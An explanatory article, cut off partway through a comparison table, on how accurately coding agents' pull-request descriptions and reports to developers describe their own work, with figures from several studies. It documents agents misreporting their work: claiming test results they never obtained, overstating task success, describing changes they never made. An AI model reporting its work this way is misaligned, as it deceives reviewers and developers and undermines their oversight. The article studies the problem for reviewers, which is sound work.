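# Pull request descriptions and completion claims by coding agents as evidence for reviewers

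## What do coding agents write about their own work, and who relies on it?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and delivers code with little step-by-step direction. OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin are widely used examples. When an agent finishes a task, it hands over the changed code with a written account of what it changed, why, and whether the result works. The account often contains a completion claim, a statement that the task, or a named part of it, is finished or works. Reviewers, who may be people or other language models, use the account to decide which parts of the code to inspect and whether to accept the change.

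Coding agents describe their own changes, as human programmers do, but often no person has watched the agent work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action. The agent's report therefore often becomes the main record of what happened.

### From task to merge

A coding agent starts from a request. A developer either types the request into a tool on their own machine or assigns the agent an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the project's page. If the request states what the change must do, it serves as the specification, and it is valuable to a reviewer because the agent did not write it. The agent then reads and edits files, runs commands and reacts to the output, often over many rounds. Its messages, tool calls and tool outputs are together called the trajectory.

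The agent saves its edits as commits, each with a short message. The agent or its user then opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge the commits into the project, with a title and a description. The PR page shows the diff, the exact lines that the change adds, removes or alters. Many projects also run continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests each proposed change independently of its author. Before the merge, a reviewer reads some or all of this, may comment or ask for changes, and approves or rejects the PR.

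*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of agent-written PRs, describes a typical case in which someone assigned an issue to Copilot and the agent submitted a patch as a PR with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent answered with another commit and a reply. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that developers often run Codex and Claude Code from their own environment. Copilot and Devin post from bot accounts, but *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) notes that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open PRs through the account of the developer who launched them, so a maintainer can be reading an agent's prose under a colleague's name.

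GitHub counted 110 million pull requests (PRs) in September 2026 that began with an agent's first draft. That was more than 40% of the month's PRs, up from 17% in March, according to the company's annual Octoverse report as relayed by EconoTimes in *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). In September, 90% of agent-begun PRs merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the others, according to the same report's figures as given by the Japanese outlet @IT in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026).

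An outside count is much lower. Amplifying (2026), a tracker of coding agents, found a public sign of an agent in 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public PRs it sampled on GitHub, in data as of December 1. Both numbers could be right, because GitHub's totals generally include private repositories and an agent working through its user's account may leave no public mark. But the 40% is GitHub's own count, and it measures activity, not quality. Several studies draw on AIDev, whose 932,791 PRs stop at August 1, 2025, so they describe agents from before most of this growth.

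### Three texts about the same work

The agent writes three kinds of text along the way, and together they form the author's account.

Each commit message belongs to a single commit. The agent writes it when committing, usually in one or a few lines, to describe the edits it has just made.

The PR description covers the whole proposal, which may span many commits. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) calls it the primary channel for communicating changes to human reviewers. Agents usually write it after coding, but some products open a draft PR as soon as someone assigns the task and fill in the description as the work proceeds. This may be why reviewers see boilerplate such as "I'm starting to work on it", which Gong and colleagues tell them to look out for.

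The final report is the message an agent leaves in the session for the developer who gave it the task. In it, the agent may make claims that can't be checked against any file, because details such as whether a command ran, which version of the program a test checked, or where the agent deployed the result might not be recorded in one.

The model generates all three texts the same way, from whatever its context holds: the request, its own earlier messages, and as much of the trajectory as still fits. It may or may not reread the diff first. Git, the software that stores the commits, accepts any message with any commit, and GitHub accepts any description with any diff, so by default only the agent keeps the text consistent with the code. Estimates of how often the two disagree depend heavily on the definition of disagreement. Gong and colleagues scored 1.7% of PR descriptions as badly inconsistent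 with the code, while Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports they sampled.

### One description, four claims

The following example is invented. Users of a photo-archiving program complain that uploads of large files over slow connections fail with a timeout. A developer assigns the issue to an agent. The agent edits the program's upload client so that a failed upload starts again, up to three more times, and opens a PR with this description:

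> Adds a retry to the upload client. Fixes the reported timeouts. All 212 tests pass. No other callers are affected.

"Callers" are the other parts of the program that use the same function. A reviewer would need a different record to check each of the four sentences, even though they look alike.

| Claim | Record that settles it | Where a reviewer finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a retry | The diff | On the PR page |
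| Fixes the reported timeouts | A run in which the old code times out and the new code does not | In the trajectory, if the agent did such a run; otherwise the reviewer has to do it |
| All 212 tests pass | The output of the test command on the final version of the code | In the trajectory, or in CI if CI runs the same tests |
| No other callers are affected | A search for every use of the function, and a reading of each | In the trajectory, if the agent searched; otherwise the reviewer has to search |

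A reviewer can easily check the claim "Adds a retry" by reading a dozen lines of the diff and finding the loop. But the diff shows only that the code was added, not that it works. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was meant to create the tables, and asserted that the tables would now exist before other components queried them. The calls were in the code, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared. Every chunk of database commands began with a comment, and the routine discarded any chunk that began that way.

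The claim "fixes the reported timeouts" would be false if, for example, the server closes any connection after 30 seconds and the file takes 40 seconds to transfer. All four attempts would then fail, just as the single attempt did. The 30-second limit is set in the server's configuration, so a reviewer wouldn't find it in the diff. To check the claim, they need to run the old and new code with a large file over a slow connection.

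The test claim needs an execution record from the version of the code it describes. If the agent ran the suite, saw 212 passes and then edited one more line, the output is from an earlier version. Yang and colleagues state the general requirement that evidence must match the object, the conditions and the state that a claim is about.

The diff is almost no help in checking the claim "no other callers are affected", because any damage would be in code that the agent did not touch. Suppose a nightly backup script calls the same upload function and already makes up to four attempts of its own. The two retry loops now nest, so a server that is down receives 16 attempts from each backup instead of 4. A search of the repository would find the script, but not a caller in another team's repository.

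Three of the four claims depend on something outside the diff. If the agent produced it at all, it is mostly in the trajectory, which reviewers often do not have. The main tables in Li and colleagues' dataset hold PR descriptions, comments, reviews, commits, diffs, linked issues and event histories from GitHub, but no trajectories. Some products, including Copilot, make the session log available with the PR. If the agent ran on a colleague's laptop, the log may well have stayed there.

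### Correct code, a true account, a complete account

A good description can accompany bad code, because the correctness of the code, the truth of the agent's account and the completeness of that account are separate properties. The code is correct if it does what the specification asks without breaking anything else. The account is complete if it mentions every change a reviewer would want to know about. Any one of these properties can fail while the other two hold, as the upload client example shows.

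For example, an agent trying to fix upload timeouts writes that it added a retry, that the timeout still occurs when it tests with a large file, that all 212 tests pass, and that the backup script also calls this function. The uploads still fail, but the description is accurate and mentions every change, so a reviewer knows not to merge the PR as a fix and knows where to continue the work.

Suppose now that the retry works and causes no problems for callers, but the agent reports 212 passing tests when 209 passed and 3 were skipped because they need a network connection. The code is correct and the description covers every change, but one sentence in the description is false. In a less clear case, the agent never ran the suite, although all 212 tests would have passed. Its claim happens to be true, but it had no grounds for making it. Yang and colleagues count both claims that go beyond the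 records and claims that contradict them as unfaithful, but note that an unsupported claim isn't necessarily false.

If the agent also upgraded the program's networking library, the description fails only on completeness. The upgrade does no harm and all four sentences in the description are true, but none of them mentions the upgrade. A reviewer who uses the description to decide which files to read will probably not open the file that lists library versions. Gong and colleagues put descriptions that leave out significant changes in a separate category from descriptions that claim changes the agent never made.

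Evidence about one property therefore does not establish the others. A successful CI run is evidence about the code, but not about whether the description omits the library upgrade. If the agent reports a false test count, that is a reason to examine the code more closely, but it does not show that the retry is broken.

### Who reads the account

The developer who delegated the task is the best-equipped reader of the agent's report, because they know what they asked for and can usually open the trajectory. But according to Yang and colleagues, many developers hand off the task, come back to a report, and use summaries of the changes to decide what to look into. In "vibe coding", where developers state goals in plain language and give the generated code minimal review, the report may be most of what they read.

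This developer may also be the last person to look at the PR. In AIDev's subset of repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough gauge of popularity), 39.7% of agent PRs received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*. The rest may still have been read, since a developer can check code carefully without leaving a trace on GitHub. Merge times still suggest haste. Across 391 Java repositories, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found a median time to merge of 0.6 hours for agent-supported PRs and 9.7 hours for human-authored ones, although the agent-supported PRs changed more Java code (a median of 93 lines against 52). The typical repository in that sample had 3 stars and 3 people opening PRs, so many of these developers were presumably merging their own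 agents' work.

A maintainer who did not delegate the task has less information than one who did. They have the PR page, but often not the trajectory or the prompt that started the work, and frequently no independent specification. Li and colleagues record 4,923 links between PRs and issues for the 33,596 PRs in their curated subset, so at most about 15% of those PRs have a linked issue in the data. For many of the others, the description may be the only statement of what the change was for, leaving the maintainer to compare the agent's work with the agent's own version of the task.

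Some reviewers are themselves language models, which judge another agent's work by reviewing a diff or grading a trajectory. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopted coding agents. Developers of AI models also use such graders in evaluation and training. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits a stated success without examining the records rewards the report instead of the work, and that training on its verdicts may reinforce unverified claims of success.

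The least visible reader is a later agent. When work spans several sessions, an agent that resumes it in a fresh context depends on the commit messages, PR descriptions, reports and other records that the previous agent left. For example, a week after the upload PR merges, a developer might ask a new agent why the nightly backup is sending the server too many requests. The agent might then find "No other callers are affected" in the project's history, accept it, and look for the fault elsewhere.

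## How often do pull request descriptions disagree with the code?

The PR description is the easiest of the three texts in an agent's account to study in bulk, because GitHub stores it beside the diff. Gong and colleagues examined 23,247 PRs by five coding agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) for message-code inconsistency, meaning that the description didn't match the change. This is the only large-scale estimate of its kind, and it is probably too low, because it comes from a formula that compares rough features of the description and the diff without checking individual statements. It also covers only agents from 2025 or earlier.

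### A score built from three rough signals

The PRs come from AIDev's subset of repositories with more than 100 stars. Gong and colleagues kept closed PRs from projects with permissive licences and dropped the rarer types of task. They then gave each PR three marks:

- Scope: does the length of the description suit the amount of code that changed?
- File type: if the description mentions tests or documentation, for example, did the agent change any such files?
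- Task type: does the wording suit the PR's label, such as bug fix or new feature?

The overall score is a weighted sum that runs from 0 to 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

File type has the largest weight because Gong and colleagues consider it the most concrete evidence. A PR that scores below 0.61 counts as highly inconsistent.

With these weights and this threshold, a PR that gets zero for file type but full marks for scope and task type scores 0.60, so the formula flags it. A PR that gets zero only for scope, or only for task type, scores 0.70 and passes. The formula can therefore flag a PR just because its description announces new tests when no test file changed, but it flags a five-word description of a thousand-line change only if the PR has another fault too.

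To choose the threshold, two of the researchers read 600 PRs and labelled each one aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.892, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). They then picked the threshold that best reproduced the "misaligned" label, counting partially aligned PRs as aligned.

| Agent | PRs | Flagged | Share flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
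| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% | 7.7–9.9% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% | 3.2–6.4% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% | 0.2–3.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% | 0.6–0.9% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% | 0.2–0.7% |

Codex wrote 72% of these PRs, so the overall rate of 1.7% mostly reflects Codex. Weighting each agent equally gives an average of 3.1%. The rates for Claude Code and Devin are based on only 2 and 11 flagged PRs, respectively. The rate also varied by type of work, though less than by agent. The formula flagged 4.0% of chores (routine maintenance) and 3.5% of refactorings, but only 1.0% of documentation and test PRs. However, it flagged 13.7% of Copilot's test PRs.

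Some of the gap between agents could come from how long their descriptions usually are, since the scope mark depends on length. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, in a set of PRs that fix performance problems, Codex writes about 40 words per description while Copilot and Devin write 250 to 400. Gong and colleagues concede that their score may penalise short descriptions even when they are accurate. But Copilot and Devin write descriptions of similar length and are at opposite ends of the table, so length can't be the main reason for the gap.

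### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

On the 600 labelled PRs, the formula had a precision of 0.742, so about 74% of the PRs it flagged were misaligned. Its recall was 0.548, so it found about 55% of the misaligned PRs. A simple correction for both kinds of error starts with the 406 flagged PRs, of which about 301 (406 × 0.742) should be misaligned. If those are 54.8% of all misaligned PRs, the total is about 550 (301 / 0.548), or 2.4% of the 23,247 PRs.

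Gong and colleagues stratified the 600 PRs by agent, task type and score so that every group was included. Because the sample was not random, the 2.4% is not a fair estimate. Stratifying is sensible for choosing a threshold, but it distorts recall.

A rough reconstruction from the published rates gives 42 misaligned PRs in the sample of 600. The formula flagged 23 of these and missed 19, and it wrongly flagged 8 others. It therefore flagged 31 of the 600, or 5.2%, about three times the share it flagged in the full data. PRs with low scores were clearly over-represented in the sample, which makes the formula look better at finding misaligned PRs than it is. Of the 569 labelled PRs it did not flag, 19 were misaligned, or 3.3%. If the same share of the 22,841 unflagged PRs in the full data were misaligned, they would add about 760 cases to the 301, and the overall rate would be 4.6%.

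The second estimate is no more trustworthy than the first. It depends on 19 PRs, and the labelled sample may also have overrepresented borderline scores and PRs from the worse agents, which would push the estimate up. A reasonable guess seems to be that between 2% and 5% of descriptions are plainly wrong about the change.

These numbers all exclude partially aligned PRs. A description with one false sentence among ten true ones would presumably get that label, and that case should worry a reviewer most.

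### Changes that never arrived

Gong and colleagues also sorted mismatches by type, this time including partial ones. Of the 974 PRs they had labelled by then (the original 600 and 374 more that the formula had flagged), 432 were partially or wholly misaligned. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drafted a list of eight types, which two annotators refined and used to classify the 432 PRs by hand.

The most common type was "phantom changes" (45.4%, about 196 PRs), where the description claims a change that the agent did not make. In the upload example, the description would mention a retry that isn't in the diff. Understated scope, as with the unmentioned library upgrade, came next at 22.0%. Another 18.8% had placeholder or boilerplate text instead of a real description. The other five types made up the remaining 14%.

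The definition of a phantom change covers PRs that the agent abandoned before writing any code, as well as false claims of finished work. Copilot can leave such abandoned PRs because it is one of the products that open a PR as soon as they get a task, and its first commit is empty, according to the VS Code documentation page *GitHub Copilot coding agent*. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) also reports that in 99% of Copilot's PRs containing tests, the commits present at the start modified no files. If the session crashes or the user cancels it before Copilot writes any code, the PR stays on GitHub with a title, perhaps a plan, and an empty diff.

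In such a case, the title may not be the agent's claim. Copilot used the user's prompt as the initial title until a change that GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). A developer who typed "Implement a CSV to Markdown converter in Rust" would get a PR with that title before the agent had written any code. Gong and colleagues treat the title as part of the description, so an annotator comparing the title with an empty diff could reasonably record a phantom change.

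The paper does not separate empty PRs from ones that contain code and misdescribe it, but its findings and advice suggest that many of the flagged PRs were empty. Copilot accounts for 234 of the 406 flagged PRs, and 74.0% of its mismatches were phantom changes, compared with 45.4% overall. Only 8 of those 234 PRs merged, which is consistent with abandoned drafts. Gong and colleagues also advise agent users to verify that the agent committed anything, and reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) and "[Failed]".

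*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) gives a very rough idea of how many rejected bug-fix PRs are empty. It covers 306 fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude that maintainers had closed without merging. Of these, 26 were rejected because of a problem on the provider's side, where the agent had failed, become unreachable or hit a usage limit. The median amount of changed code for these 26 was zero, so at least 13 were empty. Since the 306 are a random sample of 1,497 rejected fixes, the whole set should contain about 60 empty ones or more. Gong and colleagues flagged 113 bug-fix PRs in an overlapping set that was filtered differently and included Codex. Empty PRs could explain a good part of those 113, but the two sets don't match closely enough to estimate a percentage.

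The distinction matters because a description with an empty diff misleads almost nobody, since the reviewer sees no changed files and closes the PR. The dangerous description accompanies a real diff of several hundred lines and is wrong about something inside it. One maintainer in the sample of Abujadallah and colleagues closed a fix with the comment "this PR is not doing what it says", which could refer to either kind. The formula is best at detecting the harmless kind, because an empty diff can't contain any of the file types that the description mentions.

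Copilot's 8.7% also comes from an earlier version of the product. On July 30, 2025, GitHub announced in *Copilot coding agent keeps pull request titles and bodies up to date* (2025) that the agent would revise its description as it responded to review comments. Before that, a description could be accurate at first and become outdated after the next commit. The data end two days after the announcement. VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*, which covers the renamed Copilot cloud agent, still describes the empty first commit.

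### Descriptions that resemble their diffs

Two other studies of AIDev instead measured how closely descriptions match the code on average, and their results look much more reassuring.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compares 24,014 merged PRs by agents with 5,081 merged PRs by people. For each PR, the researchers used CodeBERT, a language model trained on code and English, to convert the PR's text and the diff's added and deleted lines into embeddings. These are lists of numbers that are similar for texts about similar things. They then measured how closely the text matched the changed lines using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The mean similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. With a second model, GraphCodeBERT, the means were 0.825 and 0.782.

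By this measure, agents describe their changes at least as well as people do. But the study covers only merged PRs with a usable diff, so it leaves out the empty and abandoned ones that probably make up much of Gong and colleagues' list. The mean of 0.936 is also hard to interpret, because the lowest score for any agent PR was 0.724 and Ogenrwot and Businge don't report what a description would score against an unrelated PR's diff. If that score were 0.90, the mean would be much less impressive. A simpler measure based on shared words gave only 0.12 for agents and 0.10 for people, because English sentences and program code share few words.

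Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents' descriptions matched the code better than people's for single commits, but slightly worse for whole PRs. For each commit, they had a model trained to write commit messages generate one from the diff, then measured how similar the real message was. The median similarity was 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. GPT-4o also rated the quality of the messages, giving agents a median of 4 out of 10 and people 2. At the PR level, people scored 0.88 and agents 0.86.

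Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual edits precisely but have trouble combining them into a summary. The commit-level evidence for the first claim is stronger than the PR-level evidence for the second. The PR-level score compares the description with the commit messages, not with the diff, so an agent that repeats a commit message's mistake in the description scores higher. A person who helpfully explains in the description why the change is needed could score lower, because the commit messages may not mention the reason. The PR-level gap is also small, and the median agent PR has only one commit to summarise.

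GPT-4o's ratings need caution for a different reason. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used a language model to judge whether PRs contained suitable evidence of testing, and compared 1,454 agent PRs with human PRs from the same repositories. The agents' PRs did better, contrary to the researchers' prediction, but the gaps shrank by 34% to 60% after they adjusted for size, linked issues and added tests. Only one question was decided by a fixed rule, which used the changed files and not the description, and on that question the adjusted difference was no longer distinguishable from zero. Dautovi and Wu conclude that a model's verdict partly reflects how a PR is presented. Their tool also agreed poorly with human labels, so the results are more a warning about using a model as the judge than a finding about agents.

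### One false sentence

A description can have a high similarity score and still be false. Suppose the agent describes its change to the upload client in twelve sentences. Eleven accurately cover the retry loop, the pause between attempts, the new log messages and the files involved. The twelfth is "The client retries only after a timeout." In the diff, the loop catches every error, including a rejected password. One mistyped password now produces four failed logins, which may be enough to lock the user's account. A reviewer who believes the sentence has no reason to check which errors the loop catches.

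Gong and colleagues' formula gives this description the same score as a correct one, because the description's length, the file types it mentions and its bug-fix vocabulary don't depend on whether the twelfth sentence is true.

An embedding might reflect a small difference, but the false sentence contains the right words (client, retry, timeout) and is about the right part of the program. As a simplified calculation, suppose that a description's similarity is the average over its sentences, that each accurate sentence scores 0.94, and that the false one scores 0.90. The average falls from 0.940 to about 0.937. The standard deviation among the agent PRs in Ogenrwot and Businge's study is 0.033, about ten times that drop, so nobody could pick out this PR by its score.

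Gong and colleagues tried a newer embedding model as an alternative way to detect PRs whose descriptions don't match the code, and it flagged 60% of all PRs. In a sample labelled by humans, 8.3% of the PRs it flagged were misaligned. About 7% of the whole sample was misaligned, so picking PRs at random would have done nearly as well.

### Commit messages before coding agents

The best hand-checked comparison comes from older and smaller models. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) trained three models to write commit messages from diffs: Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and CCT5, a much smaller specialist model. Each model wrote messages for 268 diffs, and people checked the messages against the code. The share of messages containing a hallucination ranged from 14.2% for Qwen to 21.6% for Llama.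 Nearly all of these hallucinations were statements that conflicted with the code.

In one example, a model wrote that a change to Nomad, a program for running software across many machines, fixed a recovery procedure "for protocol version 3", but the new code applied to versions below 3. The program and number in the message are correct, but the condition is backwards. The twelfth sentence about the upload client contains the same kind of error.

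Liu and colleagues also tested whether similarity scores could detect such messages. CodeBERT, the model Ogenrwot and Businge used to get their figure of 0.936, had a detection score of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Liu and colleagues combined several measures in a statistical model, higher CodeBERT similarity was associated with more hallucination. A message that reuses names from the diff can score as very similar to it and still misdescribe what the code does with them.

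These rates are out of date and don't transfer to coding agents. The three models were given only a fragment of someone else's change, whereas an agent has usually just written the code it describes and can open the surrounding files. Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of cost. People who read each message against its diff found errors in roughly one in five or one in seven, and were unsure about another 6% to 16%. Even this short reading task was difficult. In two pilot rounds, the annotators' agreement on commit messages reached a kappa of only 0.30 and then 0.38 before they discussed their differences.

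No study seems to have taken a sample of agents' PR descriptions, split each into separate claims and checked every claim against the diff, although the technique is familiar from other kinds of text. Yang and colleagues cite FActScore, which breaks a passage into its smallest factual claims and tests each against a chosen source. Their own study is the nearest equivalent for coding agents. It checks individual claims in the reports that agents give to developers, using the session records rather than the diff.

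## How often do agents' reports to developers contain false claims?

Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports that coding agents gave to developers with the records of the sessions that produced them. They found that 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradict or do not support. No other study seems to give as direct a figure for everyday use. But the sessions come from volunteers, and the rate depends on how the annotators distinguished untested claims from unsupported ones.

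### Sessions that developers chose to publish

The reports come from a public dataset that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues describe in *SWE-chat* (2026). Developers can use Entire, an open-source logging tool, to save each session with a coding agent to a separate branch of their repository. The log contains the prompts, the agent's replies, its tool calls and their output, and Entire links it to the resulting commit. By September 2026, the researchers had collected almost 18,000 sessions, with 2 million tool calls, from 707 public repositories. Yang and colleagues cite the first release, from April 2026, which had less than a third as many sessions, 85% of them with Claude Code.

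These logs let a reader see whether the agent ran the tests and what the tests printed, which is the most important information missing from the GitHub data. Their drawback is that they come from early adopters of a new tool who work on public code and don't mind strangers reading their sessions. About 16% of the sessions in the September release come from Entire's own repository.

The dataset also misses many failures, because a log only becomes public along with committed code, so sessions whose output the developer discarded are usually missing. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could affect their success ratings, in which a language model gave the average session 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the average would be 58.6. There is no such calculation for false claims, but discarded sessions seem more likely than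 most to contain one.

### What counted as unfaithful

Yang and colleagues randomly selected 500 sessions that they had not used to develop their methods. They took one complete report from each of the 467 sessions that had one, then excluded 16 reports as outside their scope and 16 more that they could not decide about, which left 435. One researcher labelled the claims in each report by reading the conversation and tool records that led up to it, and another verified the labels.

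A claim counted as faithful if the records supported it, including its scope, its conditions and the version of the work it referred to. It counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it identifiably went beyond what they established. Claims with missing or inconclusive evidence stayed unresolved and did not count toward the 37%.

Under this rule, an untested claim is not necessarily unfaithful. In one report, the agent wrote that installing packages with npm, the JavaScript package manager, had generated a package-lock.json file. The agent never checked whether the file existed, but the annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent before, the installation had succeeded in that folder, and npm normally creates the file.

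In the upload example, "Adds a retry" would be faithful even if the agent never ran the new code. "All 212 tests pass" would be unfaithful if the agent never ran the suite, because it would be reporting a result it didn't obtain. The rule leaves sentences like "Fixes the reported timeouts" to judgement. If the edit looks sensible but the agent never tried a large upload, one annotator could read the sentence as a fair description of the edit's purpose, and another as a claim about an outcome the agent never observed. We can't tell from the study how often two people would disagree about such sentences, because the second researcher verified the first one's labels instead of labelling the reports separately.

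### A few reports with many false claims

Of the 162 affected reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. Because 100 of the 162 contained more than one, a developer who catches one false claim in a report has good reason to check the rest.

The worst reports probably contain most of the unfaithful claims. Yang and colleagues also built an automated detector and published its error rates on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. Those rates are consistent with each other only if about 480 of the claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. Reports with one or two unfaithful claims account for at most 148 of these, so the 57 worst reports must have contained roughly 70% of the total, or about six each on average.

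The 37% figure counts every false claim equally. One report got a count wrong but still gave a usable comparison of two directories, and it appears to count as much as a report of a fix that doesn't exist. The sample is also small enough that chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 33% to 42%. The researchers took one report per session, so a report from a long session with many deliveries was less likely to be selected than one from a short session. Yang and colleagues therefore present the figure as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They add that it omits false claims they could not resolve or did not extract from the report, so the true share in the sample could be higher.

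### What the agents got wrong

Yang and colleagues sorted false claims by type using a separate collection, drawn from 1,221 cases of inaccurate self-reporting that an earlier study had found in developers' conversations with agents. They kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This gave 395 claims, 339 of which had records good enough to establish what was wrong.

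| Category | Claims | Share | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent reports the work as more complete, or working in more situations, than it is |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent gets a number, an action or the result of a check wrong |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent presents a guess about a cause as fact, or states a wrong rule about how a tool behaves |
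| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong source, component or version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

In almost half of the cases of overstated success (110 claims), the agent said that something was fully complete or correct when a required part was missing or still broken. In 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour that the code did not produce in some relevant situation. For example, one agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the user's search page always requested 100 results, so the new default never applied.

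In 56 claims, the agent treated a real intermediate step as proof of the final result. In the database fix described earlier, for example, the agent inferred from the calls it had added that the missing tables would exist, but the routine discarded every SQL statement. The three counts add up to 237 instead of 235 because the groups overlap slightly.

The other categories contain smaller slips, though some have serious consequences. One agent pushed a fix for a project's release process and told the user that the fix was "already on that PR". The PR had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so the new commit was on the branch but not in the merged code. Another agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that was possible, the agent listed the directory and counted ten. A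 third agent explained a missing completion message by saying that the tool never prints it during a dry run, which is a trial run that changes nothing. The user replied with dry-run output that contained the message.

In most of these cases the agent had done real work, such as raising the limit, adding the calls, pushing the fix or creating the four files. Yang and colleagues don't count how often this happens, but their categories suggest that entirely invented work is rare. Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what a particular action had changed. Some of those 13 also involved real work. For example, one agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had imported the tooltip's code without displaying it.

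Many of the "phantom changes" that Gong and colleagues found in PR descriptions were probably in empty, abandoned PRs. By contrast, a developer who reads an agent's report at the end of a working session usually has a change to look at. If the diff contains the edit the agent described, the developer has confirmed the part of the report that was already likely to be true.

The proportions in the table may not hold for false claims in general, because they cover only claims that a user noticed and an agent then admitted were false. Users can easily notice overstated success because they try the feature and it fails, but they may never notice a wrong explanation of a bug if the bug happens to go away. Yang and colleagues did not break down the 162 unfaithful reports in their random sample by these categories, so there is no direct check on how much this selection skews the proportions.

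### When developers object

The earlier and much larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these sessions, 5,785 came from SWE-chat. The other 14,789 came from chat histories that developers had exported with a tool called SpecStory and committed to public repositories. Most of the SpecStory sessions took place in a code editor, while the SWE-chat sessions were on the command line.

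The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each session and list the episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In a second pass, the same model cut the 29,896 candidates to 16,118 by removing those that the quoted conversation did not support. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode, with more than one label allowed.

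Inaccurate self-reporting was the third most common label, at 22.58% (about 3,640 episodes), after violations of an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreadings of what the developer wanted (26.95%). The label covers false statements about the present state of the agent's own work, such as claiming a success that did not happen or an action the agent did not take, but not predictions that turned out wrong. In one session, a developer asked the agent to verify item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place and the whole chain functioned. The developer's next message was a database error caused by a missing column that the new feature needed.

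Tang and colleagues also tried to establish why each episode happened, choosing among six causes such as a vague instruction, acting before looking at the project, and losing track of earlier context. Their chat logs are a poor source on why agents report falsely. For inaccurate self-reporting, 48.17% of the cause labels were "cannot determine", compared with 26.85% for all episodes. The cause often depends on something the chat doesn't show, such as the state of the project or what a command did. The causes that GPT-5.4 did assign are also uncertain. Two human annotators gave the same cause labels in 65% of the episodes they both read, and GPT-5.4 matched their agreed labels in 72%. The clearest pattern was that 27.56% of the inaccurate self-reporting episodes also involved a violated instruction, where the agent claimed to have met a developer's condition when it visibly had not.

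The figures on how episodes ended cover all kinds of episode, not just false reports. The conversation showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, but others may also have been fixed, since developers seldom write back to say that something now works. Where the resolution was visible, the agent had fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% of cases, the developer had taken over in 5.52%, and the agent had corrected itself without prompting in 2.99%. The last figure understates how often agents correct themselves, because the data include only episodes in which the developer objected at some point and so omit false claims that an agent withdrew before anyone complained.

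### A growing share of a shrinking problem

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, while the share involving inaccurate self-reporting grew. That share could have grown because other problems declined faster, rather than because agents became less honest. The shares involving faulty code and wrong diagnoses both fell over the same period.

The number of false reports per message probably fell too. The trend line that Tang and colleagues fitted drops by about 0.12 episodes per message over the 15 months, a large fall given averages of 0.132 in editor sessions and 0.051 in command-line sessions. False reports would have had to become a far larger share of episodes to offset that.

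The increase in the share is uncertain because it is statistically significant for all sessions together, but not for editor or command-line sessions separately. Self-reporting problems make up more of the episodes on the command line (26.66%) than in editors (20.36%), so part of the increase could be due to command-line sessions becoming more common in the later months.

### Why 1.7%, 22.58% and 37.24% can all be right

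*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research lab Transluce, found severe "overselling" of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Yang and colleagues drew their much higher figure of 37% from the same dataset.

| Study | Rate | Of what | Checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 1.7% | 23,247 PRs | Rough features of the diff |
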